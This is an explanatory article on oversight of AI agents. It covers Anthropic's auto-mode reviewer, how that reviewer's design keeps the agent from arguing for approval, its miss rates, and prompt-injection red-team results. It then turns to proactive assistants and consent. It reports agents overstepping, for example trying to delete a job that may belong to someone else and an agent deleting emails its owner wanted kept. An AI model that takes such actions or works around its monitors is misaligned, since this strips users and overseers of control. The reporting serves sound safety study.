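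Everything else goes to a second Claude model, the reviewer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reviews it again more carefully, which clears most of the safe actions stopped by mistake. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the actions Claude has taken or proposed. The harness removes Claude's explanations so they cannot persuade the reviewer to approve an action. Separate software scans incoming web pages and files for planted instructions and warns Claude about any it finds.

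Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly to catch honest mistakes and what it calls overeager behavior, where the agent tries to help but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user said "cancel my job", referring to a task running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else.

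The reviewer therefore looks for evidence that the user authorized the specific action, and treats everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. If the mug shop's assistant used a similar reviewer, the reviewer would see the request to tidy the calendar and the proposed $480 payment, but not the assistant's argument that the owner always pays on time. It should block the payment and return the reason, and the assistant could then mention the invoice to the owner instead. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user. If it is running without a screen where it can ask, it ends the session.

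Under the default rules, the reviewer must also block Claude from installing unrequested cron jobs, the scheduled commands that programmers used before routines, because an unnoticed one could keep running long after the session ended. The reviewer considers what the user requested, so it can allow a cron job that the user asked for. Anthropic does not say in its articles on auto mode whether creating one of Claude's own scheduled tasks always needs a person's approval. The same reasoning would support requiring it, since one approval covers many later actions.

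Anthropic published error rates for an early version of the reviewer. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Claude in employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. The 17% figure is the most relevant to unrequested actions, but it represents only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic said the reviewer was much better than having no checks, but arguably a step backward for someone who carefully approved every action.

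On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and Team plans, although people who had chosen another setting could keep it. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps. The evidence it published in August came only from Claude Code, where the work is mostly programming and many changes can be undone, whereas a sent email or a refund is harder to take back.

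### People and the reviewer compared

Anthropic supported the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, recruited through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the researchers recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

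The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
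| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Those six were about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed. An extra prompt for every action would therefore have added very little safety in this setting and brought back all the interruptions.

Testers also became less attentive during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The testers' decline is stronger evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because refusing these commands was always correct.

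The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work. They were not using their own code, had nothing to lose, and may have wanted to finish and get paid. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how well people or the reviewer would spot a subtle mistake. It covered only coding, and a shop owner might pay more attention to a refund request with a customer's name on it. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The gap is so large that these limitations probably do not reverse the result for long series of coding prompts, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people catch errors in general.

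Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. However, the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who did not, and a model graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs overall.

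Anthropic commissioned two outside organizations to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used the results to improve the reviewer, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on three Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. In the same test, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automated review in Codex, though OpenAI released a new version of that review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

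The reviewer may have contributed only a little to the perfect score. With permission checks turned off and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of just 0.09% of the time, so most of the resistance in this test came from the models.

Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and favored running agents without access to data or tools that could do serious harm. For the mug shop, that would mean not connecting the payment account to an assistant that only needs to manage a calendar, so no reviewer would have to catch a mistaken payment.

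### How oversight changes with experience

Long before auto mode became the default, people were approving fewer individual actions as they got used to Claude Code. In a February 2026 study of how people used the tool, Anthropic found that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

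Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with about 5% for people who had used it roughly ten times. This suggests that experienced users had stopped checking each step in advance and instead watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong. Supervising this way does not work for a routine that runs overnight.

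Growing trust is only one possible explanation for the change. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as republished in The Greek Courier, raises the possibility that some people were adjusting the settings to suit a preference they had from the start. People who disliked giving Claude so much freedom may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. The study measured how much freedom users gave Claude, not whether they were right to give it.

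The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggested that users' habits and product improvements mattered as well as the model's abilities.

Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. It cited an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Newer models can do more. But the estimate is little help in deciding how long to let a routine run a support inbox unsupervised, because a routine that issues refunds has to be right much more than half the time.

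The researchers also argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action, according to Blockchain News. They expected such rules to slow people down without making them safer, and called for better monitoring of agents in use. The later experiment with paid testers supports their objection to approval rules but does not show whether monitoring works, particularly for tasks that run overnight.

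In the February study, people typically spent some time approving actions and seeing what Claude did before they gave it more freedom. Auto mode has since let new users start with automated review on their first day, when they have much less experience of the mistakes Claude tends to make.

### What a person should still approve

The main argument for automated review is that people are bad at making the same small decision hundreds of times. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them clearly dangerous. If a person spends five seconds on each prompt, reviewing them all takes about 83 minutes. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, that person would stop one or two of the dangerous actions, whereas auto mode would stop about nine. If auto mode made errors at the rate Anthropic found in its employees' sessions, it would also block about four safe actions. Claude could often find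 another way to do that work.

Automated review also makes longer tasks practical. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. At companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, people who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes, although the most productive programmers may have been the most likely to turn it on.

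Only the owner knows some facts that a reviewer can't find in the conversation, such as that she is disputing the bill for the boxes or that a customer asking for a fourth refund is her sister. She also has to answer for the payment. An action can also be wrong even if the reviewer considers it authorized and harmless. If she asked Claude to answer customers' emails, a reviewer looking for dangerous or unauthorized actions would probably let through a reply that promises refunds within 60 days when the limit is 30. Someone who knew the limit would have to notice the mistake, or ordinary code would have to compare the reply with the policy.

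Asking a person to approve every small step gives little protection and leaves them less attentive to the few steps that matter. Approval is most valuable for actions that are rare, hard to undo, or dependent on facts that nobody has written down. Anthropic still recommends that people using Claude Code review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers rely on. Approval is similarly valuable for creating a routine that can spend money, since this may happen only a few times a year and one mistake can affect every run.

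In the mug shop, the assistant could edit the calendar freely, with deleted entries kept for a month. Automated review could cover its other routine actions, and ordinary code could check each refund against the order and the 30-day limit. The owner would approve supplier payments, unusual refunds and new routines herself, perhaps five decisions a week. Anthropic's experiment does not show how carefully people read five important requests a week, because its testers were working through long series of prompts. With the owner's agreement, the assistant's maker could test this by occasionally sending her fake payment requests with obvious errors and counting how many she approves. No real money would be involved.

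## Assistants that message first and take on tasks, September 2025 to December 2026

When an assistant chooses its own tasks, the user may not learn about a task until the assistant asks for approval. ChatGPT Pulse, an early example, avoided this problem because it only offered information. OpenAI released it on September 25, 2025, to subscribers on Pro, its most expensive individual plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes how it did research based on a user's chats, feedback and connected applications, such as a calendar, and delivered the findings as personal updates. It did this once a day, using visual summaries, according to TechRound. A screenshot in Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* shows a guide to Heathrow airport and some dinner ideas for a user with an upcoming trip.

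Users could tell Pulse which topics were useful, but ChatGPT chose what to research each day, which made Pulse a proactive assistant. A bad choice of topic wasted only a few minutes, but the assistants that followed over the next 14 months could also take actions.

### From daily updates to assistants that act

OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, spread quickly among programmers in early 2026. It ran on the user's own computer, and people talked to it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Its software also called the model every 30 minutes by default, in a regular check that its developers named a "heartbeat". Each time, the model read a short checklist, such as "look for urgent email", and either did something or returned a fixed phrase meaning that nothing needed attention, which the software discarded without messaging the user. The agent could give itself a recurring task by editing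 the checklist. Users had to decide how much access was safe to give it. One OpenClaw agent deleted emails that its owner wanted to keep.

Companies then offered assistants hosted on their own servers. Anthropic put Claude Tag into Slack channels, and a start-up called Instinct entered the same market. Meta released Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Anthropic opened its test version of Duet on October 21, and Google added Tasks to its Gemini assistant in November.

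Muse and dots were already popular with consumers by late October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* (2026). At that time, Duet was open only to paying subscribers in the United States who had joined a waitlist.

At launch, OpenAI offered dots to adults on its Pro and Business Premium plans, but excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people used them. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European countries it had left out. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) attributes the European delay to regulatory approvals.

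The default for large companies changed too. Enterprise customers started with dots switched off. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI announced on December 2 that dots were on by default for them, though Ortiz reported that the default would change on January 13, after a free trial. Either way, companies whose administrators made no decision about dots would get them.

### How an assistant finds something to do

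According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), one early tester's dot detected that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved it. Most of these products rely on similar parts for such work.

The assistant needs a computer that stays on. Each dot has a virtual Linux machine and a browser on OpenAI's servers, but it cannot at first open files on the user's computer. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a Mac owner can grant access to only one Mac at a time, and the ChatGPT app has to stay open on that Mac. Meta's Muse can join a private network that links a person's devices, and Voorhees wanted dots to be able to do the same.

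A dot gets its evidence from the applications its user has connected, and more than 4,000 are available through OpenAI's plugins. To notice a missing invoice, it might find an email about an agreed fee and then look for a matching invoice. If the tester had connected his email but not his accounting program, the dot might have reported a job as unbilled when he had already billed it.

Memory can supply context that the emails lack. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, explains that dots keep learning from feedback and pick up a user's preferences and standards over time. If a dot remembered that the tester always billed at the end of the month, it would not treat an invoice missing on the 20th as late.

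The assistant also needs triggers, and events alone are not enough. A forgotten invoice or a box supplier's failure to confirm the mug shop's order produces no event, so the assistant can notice it only if something else starts a check. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that Dots can review connected applications and run scheduled checks between conversations.

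Frequent checks find problems sooner but create more chances to interrupt the user. With a check every 30 minutes, a new problem would go unnoticed for 15 minutes on average, and the model would decide 48 times a day whether to send a message. If it sent an unnecessary message at one check in 20, the user would receive two or three of them a day.

Once the model has found something, it has to decide whether to mention it now, later or not at all. It can also do some of the work first, as the tester's dot did when it attached a finished invoice to its request for approval.

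### How Claude Tag decides whether to speak

Anthropic has described this judgment in the most detail for Claude Tag, which it changed on August 13, 2026. Until then, a small, fast classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) decided whether Claude should act on each new Slack message separately. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) gives an example of what this missed. Priya, an engineer, posts a theory about a bug, and her colleague Devon posts evidence that bears on it. Neither has time to investigate, and neither asks for help. Neither message alone called for Claude to act, but together they showed that someone should check the theory against the evidence.

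Anthropic removed the classifier. Claude now reads the messages in the context of the whole channel, its memory and any standing instructions, then does one of four things. The examples in this table are set in an imaginary Slack channel at a larger mug company.

| Move | When Claude should make it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reply in the channel | The answer is short, can be checked, and is new to the channel | Someone wonders whether a new glaze is safe in dishwashers, and the product sheet has the answer |
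| Start work in a thread | A message deserves a longer investigation | Two people mention cracked mugs from the same delivery |
| Pass the message to work under way | It adds to something Claude is already doing | A third person reports cracks an hour later |
| Stay silent | Nothing is needed | Two colleagues arrange lunch |

In the bug example, Claude Tag works as a proactive assistant. Claude chooses the task itself, then opens a thread, starts the investigation and brings in both engineers. In Wu's example, a person had assigned the bug reports to Claude Tag.

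A thread also limits the time people lose to an interruption. Suppose an unrequested message takes 15 seconds to read and would save an engineer 20 minutes if useful. In a channel of 12 people, reading it takes three minutes in total. Posting it therefore saves a net 17 minutes if it is useful and wastes three if it is not, so by Horvitz's rule Claude should post it only when the chance that it is useful is above 3 / (17 + 3), or 15%. If only the engineer had to read it, the threshold would be 0.25 / 20, or about 1%.

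Anthropic grades Claude's choices, channel by channel, against a rubric whose criteria include how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether somebody else is better placed to respond. Usefulness and confidence correspond roughly to the benefit and the probability in Horvitz's rule. The last criterion matters only in a group. For example, Claude might know the answer to a question about the returns policy, but the manager who wrote the policy may be about to change it.

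If Claude repeatedly concludes that it has nothing to add in a channel, it "goes to sleep" there until someone mentions it by name. This saves computing and avoids pointless replies, but Claude could miss the first important message after months of small talk. Team members can steer it with plain instructions, such as never to respond in a channel unless someone tags it. Any member can also switch off automatic responses for the whole channel.

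Anthropic reports that Claude is now roughly 30% better at determining when to respond unprompted and when not to, but doesn't explain what it counted. Suppose Claude used to make 20 mistakes a week in a busy channel, sending 14 unneeded messages and missing six needs. If "30% better" means 30% fewer mistakes, 14 would remain. Claude could reach that number by catching all six needs while still sending 14 unneeded messages, or by sending only eight unneeded messages while still missing six needs. Only the second change would make the channel quieter. The improvement is plausible, since the classifier could not have connected Priya's message to Devon's, but readers can infer little from the figure about how annoying Claude Tag is now.

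### What the assistants may do without asking

When a user is not working with a dot, the dot reads connected applications to look for ways to help. OpenAI calls this "proactive research". The dot's tools are read-only during this research, so it could find an unpaid invoice in the mug shop owner's email, but it could not pay the invoice or write to the supplier. It could still misunderstand an email and describe it incorrectly to the owner.

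A dot can do more when the user gives it a goal. It can suggest or complete next steps in ongoing work, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users set the goals and define what dots can do on their own. Users can also add Custom Rules, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts.

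OpenAI's examples do not always make clear who must approve an action. In one, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks earlier is now $300 cheaper. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". In another, it spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps rearrange the shifts, with no mention of approval. Changing a shift affects the volunteers as well as the organizer, so arguably it needs a person's agreement at least as much as the refund does.

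Permissions can also outlast the situation the user chose them for. ChatGPT's app permissions control when it may read from or act in a connected account. Users or workspace administrators can set defaults before anyone connects a particular app, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. If the mug shop owner chose a relaxed default when only her calendar was connected, it could later apply to her payment account unless she set a stricter rule for payments.

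Since October 28, US subscribers on OpenAI's Pro plan have been able to exchange texts with a dot, which also sends them unprompted updates. The dot can text only its own user, and nobody else can text it, so a stranger cannot plant instructions by text. The feature also does not give a dot access to the user's other text conversations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

Duet also separates watching from acting. It sends a short brief each morning with the most important items from connected applications, then messages the user only when something needs attention. Dotson (2026) reports in *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* that an automatic classifier checks what the agent does, including whether its messages would leak sensitive information, and that Duet confirms important actions with the user.

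| Product | What it reads | What it does unasked | What needs approval | Can it create a recurring task unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse (closed in June 2026) | Past chats, feedback and connected applications | Researches and writes a daily update | Nothing, as it only gave information | No; OpenAI set the daily schedule |
| OpenClaw | Files and accounts the user makes available | Works through a checklist, by default every 30 minutes | Depends on the user's settings | Yes, by editing its own checklist |
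| Claude Tag | Slack channels, its memory and standing instructions | Replies, or starts work in a thread | Anthropic's August announcement lists no specific actions, only limits that the team sets | The announcement does not say |
| Dots | Connected applications | Researches with read-only tools, prepares work, sends messages | Sensitive actions, such as a refund request | OpenAI's release notes do not say |
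| Claude Duet | Email, calendar, other connected applications and Claude's memory | Sends a morning brief and flags messages | Actions that count as important | Dotson's launch report does not mention it |

The last column matters because a recurring task turns one decision into many later actions. Among the assistants that can act, only OpenClaw has a clear answer there. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot helps someone build a website and a launch video for a side business, and then can "keep looking for leads as your business grows". The continuing search could be either an ordinary routine that the user asked for or a standing job that the dot added to a single request after finishing the website. Looking for leads does little harm while the dot only reads web pages, but the dot would need a new decision from the user before writing to the people it found.

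### One person's assistant and a team's

A dot works for one person, at least at first. Reynar objects that information often has to reach other people too. If a supplier emails one employee that a contract will renew in March instead of June, that employee's dot can read the message and update a reminder. But the colleague who manages the budget and the one who meant to cancel the contract may not hear about it. The problem is real, though Reynar's company, this+that, has an interest in the argument because it sells software for passing on such changes.

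Claude Tag, by contrast, can connect messages from several people in a channel, but it would have the renewal date only if someone had posted it there or the team had given it access to the right inbox. OpenAI also offers organizations specialist dots. Anyone who sets up an assistant for a team has to decide whose email it may read and who it may share the contents with, and a mistake in either decision could reveal one employee's correspondence to another.

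Inside OpenAI, dots start investigating as soon as a bug report appears in Slack. This works well partly because the team can already see the report and most of them want the bug fixed. Messages about pay or customer disputes would be harder to handle.

### What early users found

Ortiz had been a skeptic who rarely found a helpful use for an agent. After Ortiz opened the Dots tab in ChatGPT's phone app and completed a short setup, notifications began to arrive about things the dot had observed. Ortiz didn't have to enter anything else, and found the notifications amazing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* also praises what the assistant does without being asked, and reports that a dot found something its reviewer had completely missed.

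Voorhees used a dot more and more in the days after the September launch. It began with no access to other tools and asked for permission when a task needed one. These requests "felt natural" because they came at sensible moments. Other early tests found a real scheduling conflict, but also repeated requests for permission and missed messages. Users learn something useful about a task when the assistant first asks for access to a calendar, but they have reason to stop reading the requests if it asks for the same access again.

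The main problem for Voorhees was organization. Each user had only one dot, and all its work appeared in a single conversation with no search. Someone who discussed several projects in a day had to scroll back to find a result from that morning. This also made oversight harder, because users who can't find what an assistant did can have trouble noticing its mistakes. Voorhees moved larger projects into separate Codex threads and left the dot to manage them. In December, OpenAI announced a view of background activity where users can monitor, stop or redirect a dot's tasks.

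Proactive assistants may seem less new to experienced AI users. Hoeijmakers, who wrote *ChatGPT Dots* (2026), already used AI with access to business documents, correspondence and a calendar, and had automated recurring tasks. Hoeijmakers read OpenAI's email about dots several times without understanding what had changed. The difference began to seem clearer after a few days of use. The user started each conversation with earlier tools and decided when to return to it, whereas a dot takes on a continuing responsibility.

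Anthropic's staff have also described how they use Duet. Cherny talks through a list of tasks with it on walks, and Karan Ahuja, who leads the Duet team, uses it to schedule interviews with users. But they know the product's weaknesses and can change it. Anthropic warns other testers that Duet may misread a thread or misjudge what is urgent, and that it prioritizes work over personal errands.

These reports show that the assistants sometimes find things that matter to people, which the simulated tests could not show, but they don't reliably show how often. Reviewers remember useful notices and can write about them, but users learn of a missed message only if they discover the consequences. To measure what a dot misses, a reviewer would have to read a week of email and list everything that needed attention, which is much of the work the dot is supposed to save. Most reviewers had also used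 the assistants for only days, and Clippy had done well in short tests too.

### Help for people who do not know what to ask

When OpenAI introduced Pulse, it argued that an ordinary chat is "limited by what you know to ask for" and always leaves the next step to the user. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, developed the argument in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, writing that a chat interface lets people without technical skills use AI but still requires them to give specific instructions and understand what AI can do. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Simo's comparison with the personal assistants of the wealthy. OpenAI wanted to take that level of support and "make it available to everyone".

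The argument covers two kinds of ignorance. Some people do not know that an assistant can do a task. The owner of the mug shop might never think to ask a chatbot to compare six months of complaints, and an offer to do so would teach her that it can. Others know what the assistant can do but lack a fact that would prompt them to ask. The buyer of the TV could have asked ChatGPT for help with a refund, but had no reason to without knowing that the price had fallen. Proactive help has a clear advantage in the second case, because even an expert user cannot ask about an event he does not know has happened.

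A company could choose a less intrusive way to help people who do not know what to request. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a feature in Codex that predicts the user's next message and displays it in the message box. Pressing Tab accepts the text but does not send it, so the user can edit the request and decide whether to start the work. The feature is on by default for the Pro subscribers who can use it, and they can turn it off.

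Some evidence suggests that proactive assistants are easier for beginners. Ortiz needed almost no setup, and Anthropic designed Duet for users to message like a colleague, without writing careful prompts. Karo (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Might Be the Biggest Deal for AI Beginners*, agrees that dots make agents feel easy, but warns that they hide their reasoning, which could prevent people from learning how the work is done. A beginner who has never written an instruction for a refund routine may find it harder to spot a bad one. The mug shop owner learned something about her own policy when she had to write it down for her first routine. A proactive assistant could spare her that effort, but she would then miss the lesson.

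The experiments with programmers do not settle whether unrequested suggestions help people discover what an assistant can do, because the participants already knew how to do the work. A better test would recruit people with little experience of AI, give half of them unrequested suggestions, and compare how many useful tasks each group completed that were new to them as uses for an assistant. It would also have to check whether participants could recognize a mistake in the result.

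Price has so far limited the equalizing effect that Simo described. Pulse and dots launched on expensive plans, and Duet launched for paying subscribers. By December 2026 dots were available on Plus, which reaches many more people, but not on ChatGPT's free plan. If proactive assistants are as valuable as the companies believe, people who cannot afford them will be more disadvantaged until prices fall.

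### Annoyance, intrusion and revenue

The most obvious objection to unrequested messages is that they irritate people. Axios recalled Clippy's bad reputation when Pulse appeared, and VentureBeat reported that some people expected Pulse to distract users from the work it was meant to make easier. Platformer asked how often anyone would want a language model to contact them unprompted. Anthropic accepts the point in its announcement about Claude Tag, which states that "an annoying agent is worse than an unhelpful one" and that the right choice for most messages in most channels is to say nothing.

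How much a message interrupts also depends on where it arrives. Pulse's updates waited in the ChatGPT app until the user opened them. A text from a dot appears on the phone beside messages from friends and family, which people usually check quickly. The owner of the mug shop might welcome a text about a burst pipe at the warehouse but resent one about a small rise in the price of bubble wrap, even if she would have wanted to read about it that evening.

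The problem grows when people use several assistants. Suppose an employee has a dot and Duet, and both can read her email. Each sends three reasonable messages a day about it, but both report two of the same problems, so she reads six messages to learn about four things. If both assistants also draft a reply to the same customer and she approves each draft on a different device, the customer may receive two answers. OpenAI and Anthropic could each report that users accepted nearly all of its assistant's suggestions, and neither would see the duplication in its own figures.

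Some people object to the memory and access behind the messages, even when the messages help. Axios reported complaints that ChatGPT's persistent memory felt intrusive, and a concern that Pulse could lead people to share more personal details than they should. A useful message can cause discomfort by revealing how much the assistant has read. The dot that found a cheaper TV needed information about what the user bought, when, and roughly what it cost. Assistants such as Muse can also read about people who never agreed to use them but appear in a user's messages.

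An unrequested message might also serve the company that sends it more than the person who receives it. Platformer described Pulse as "a new feed to scroll", and internet companies have used feeds to bring people back to their apps more often. OpenAI did not count dots toward plan limits in the first month and later offered enterprises a free trial, which Ortiz interpreted as an attempt to get companies hooked. In December, OpenAI gave Plus users in the United States access to Wallet, which lets them approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI earned a commission from some sellers, a user could not tell from a recommendation alone whether it was the best offer or the most profitable one for OpenAI.

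How a company charges for an assistant affects how much it gains from extra messages. With a flat monthly fee, every background check costs the company money for computing, so it has a reason to let the assistant stay quiet. Altman's explanation for the limited launch suggests that this cost is substantial. If customers pay by usage, or sellers pay the company for purchases, each additional task can bring in revenue. Anthropic does not count the extra context that Claude Tag reads toward customers' usage or spending limits, which removes one possible reason to suspect that it reads whole channels to charge for them.

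The evidence so far shows that these incentives exist, but not that they have changed what any of the assistants recommend. An outside tester could test for this by giving an assistant access to accounts where the most helpful advice would cost its maker money. OpenAI advertises that a dot will catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. The tester could set up a user who pays $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, uses it twice a week for short questions, and would lose nothing by moving to a cheaper plan, and see whether the dot suggests switching.

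## Consent of users and of the people around them

Southern described dots' background research as read-only. This limits what a dot can change, but not how much it reads or what it concludes about the people who appear in a user's inbox.

A person can give a proactive assistant four kinds of consent. Consent to observation allows it to read messages, files or a calendar. Consent to inference allows it to draw conclusions that nobody wrote down, and often to store them. Consent to a standing task allows it to keep doing a job, such as checking for late payments every morning. Consent to an action covers one step that affects the outside world, such as sending a particular email.

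### How one click can cover all four

Suppose the mug shop owner wants to know when her next boxes will arrive. Her assistant offers to find out if she connects her email, and she clicks "connect". It finds the date, then goes on to do more than she asked.

| Kind of consent | What the owner had in mind | What the assistant does with the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Reading the box company's latest emails | Reads the whole inbox and every new message |
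| Inference | Working out a delivery date | Concludes from three late payments that she is short of cash |
| Standing task | None | Checks for overdue bills every morning |
| Action | None | Asks the box company for more time to pay |

The owner agreed only to a search, though each step seems to follow from the one before. The assistant has to read email to find the date and understand it to help, late payments tend to recur, and the supplier may well agree to wait. The supplier now thinks the owner is in financial trouble, but she may have paid late because the boxes arrived late.

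Software can let users decide separately whether to connect an app and whether to give the assistant a standing task in it. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, users who want ChatGPT to monitor a Slack channel describe what it should follow and what it should do about new messages. A proactive assistant that selects what to follow on its own removes the second decision.

Data read through a connection can also be used for purposes unrelated to the user's request. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examined an earlier OpenAI agent and found that, with memory switched on, ChatGPT could store some of what it read through a connector. OpenAI also trained its models on many individual users' data unless they opted out. Privacy International argued that training should require every user to opt in, as it effectively did for OpenAI's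 business customers, for whom the setting was off by default.

### When an assistant may assume the answer is yes

On one view, an assistant can infer consent to helpful, reversible acts from the working relationship. A good human assistant does many small things without asking, such as looking up the next train when her employer's is canceled. An employer who had to approve every such step would gain little from having an assistant, and would eventually tire and approve many steps without thinking. If the assistant guesses wrong about something reversible, the employer can undo it and tell her, and she knows better next time.

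The comparison leaves out some of what makes a human assistant trustworthy. She accepted the job after getting a rough description of it, her employer can dismiss her, and the law usually requires her to be loyal and keep confidences. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American nonprofit, warns in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" can wrongly suggest that software has a duty to serve its user's interests.

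Inferred consent can rest on something a person does to show agreement, such as holding out an arm to a nurse with a vaccine, or only on a prediction that the person would agree. A proactive assistant often has only the prediction, which OpenAI's latest Model Spec tells models not to treat as a decision the user has made.

People who reject inferred consent argue that nobody can consent to a task the assistant has chosen without their knowledge, because consent requires knowing what you are agreeing to and being able to refuse.

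But people often agree to a category of work without knowing every task in it. An owner who hires a bookkeeper to chase unpaid invoices has agreed to this for invoices that do not exist yet. She understands the category and could exclude parts of it, such as invoices to friends. A category like "anything helpful" excludes nothing, so she cannot predict what it covers. The argument is therefore convincing against unlimited consent, but not against consent to a category with clear limits.

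Users have to consent in advance to observation and inference by an assistant. It can ask before it sends an email, but it can suggest a task only after it has read the messages and worked out what needs doing. An approval prompt at that point comes too late for the user to consent to either step.

### A draft reply and a health reminder

Suppose a shop owner connects her inbox to an assistant for help with customer questions. A customer asks whether a mug is dishwasher-safe, and the assistant leaves a draft reply in her mailbox that she didn't request. Inferred consent is enough here, because she can delete the draft in a second and nobody else has seen it. Forbidding the draft because she didn't know about it would protect her from almost nothing.

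Now suppose the assistant finds a clinic's appointment email and a pharmacy receipt, concludes that the owner has epilepsy, and adds "renew epilepsy medication" to a calendar that her two part-time employees can see. She can delete the entry as quickly as the draft, but she cannot make employees who have already read it forget it. Anyone who relies on reversibility therefore has to consider whether an action's effects can be reversed, as well as the action itself.

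A private reminder would avoid telling other people that the owner has epilepsy, but the assistant would still have inferred it. Some people would be grateful for the reminder, since missing a dose can be dangerous. Others would not want a technology company to store the inference, particularly if it was wrong because the medicine was for the owner's son. Asking "Would you like reminders about your epilepsy medication?" does not solve the problem, because the assistant has already made the inference and other people might see the question on the phone.

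General permission to help with email is not enough for an assistant to keep track of a user's health, even though a health reminder might be more valuable than a drafted email. The assistant could ask for permission to do this during setup, before it has drawn any conclusions, and it could word its notifications neutrally.

### People who never agreed

An assistant's owner can disconnect her inbox, but the people who write to her have no such control and may not know that she uses an assistant. Not using one themselves doesn't protect them much either. If one person in ten uses an assistant that reads their email, the chance that at least one assistant reads a message sent to 12 people is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%, assuming the recipients decide independently whether to use one.

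In early October 2026, journalists reported that Meta's Muse was building profiles of people who did not use it. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzed the assistant's internal instructions. Every hour, Muse updates its records on the user and on people mentioned in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The records cover how people met, their shared interests and disputes, and "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Muse also tries to infer goals the user has not stated.

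The instructions for Meta's Muse AI call for a page on every person in the user's life, according to Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026). Karan Joshi, an AI safety researcher, extracted the instructions and gave them to WIRED. A page can include where someone lives, their birthday, past conflicts, how close they are to the user, and ways to strengthen the relationship. Muse must rely on evidence and should leave a page blank rather than invent details.

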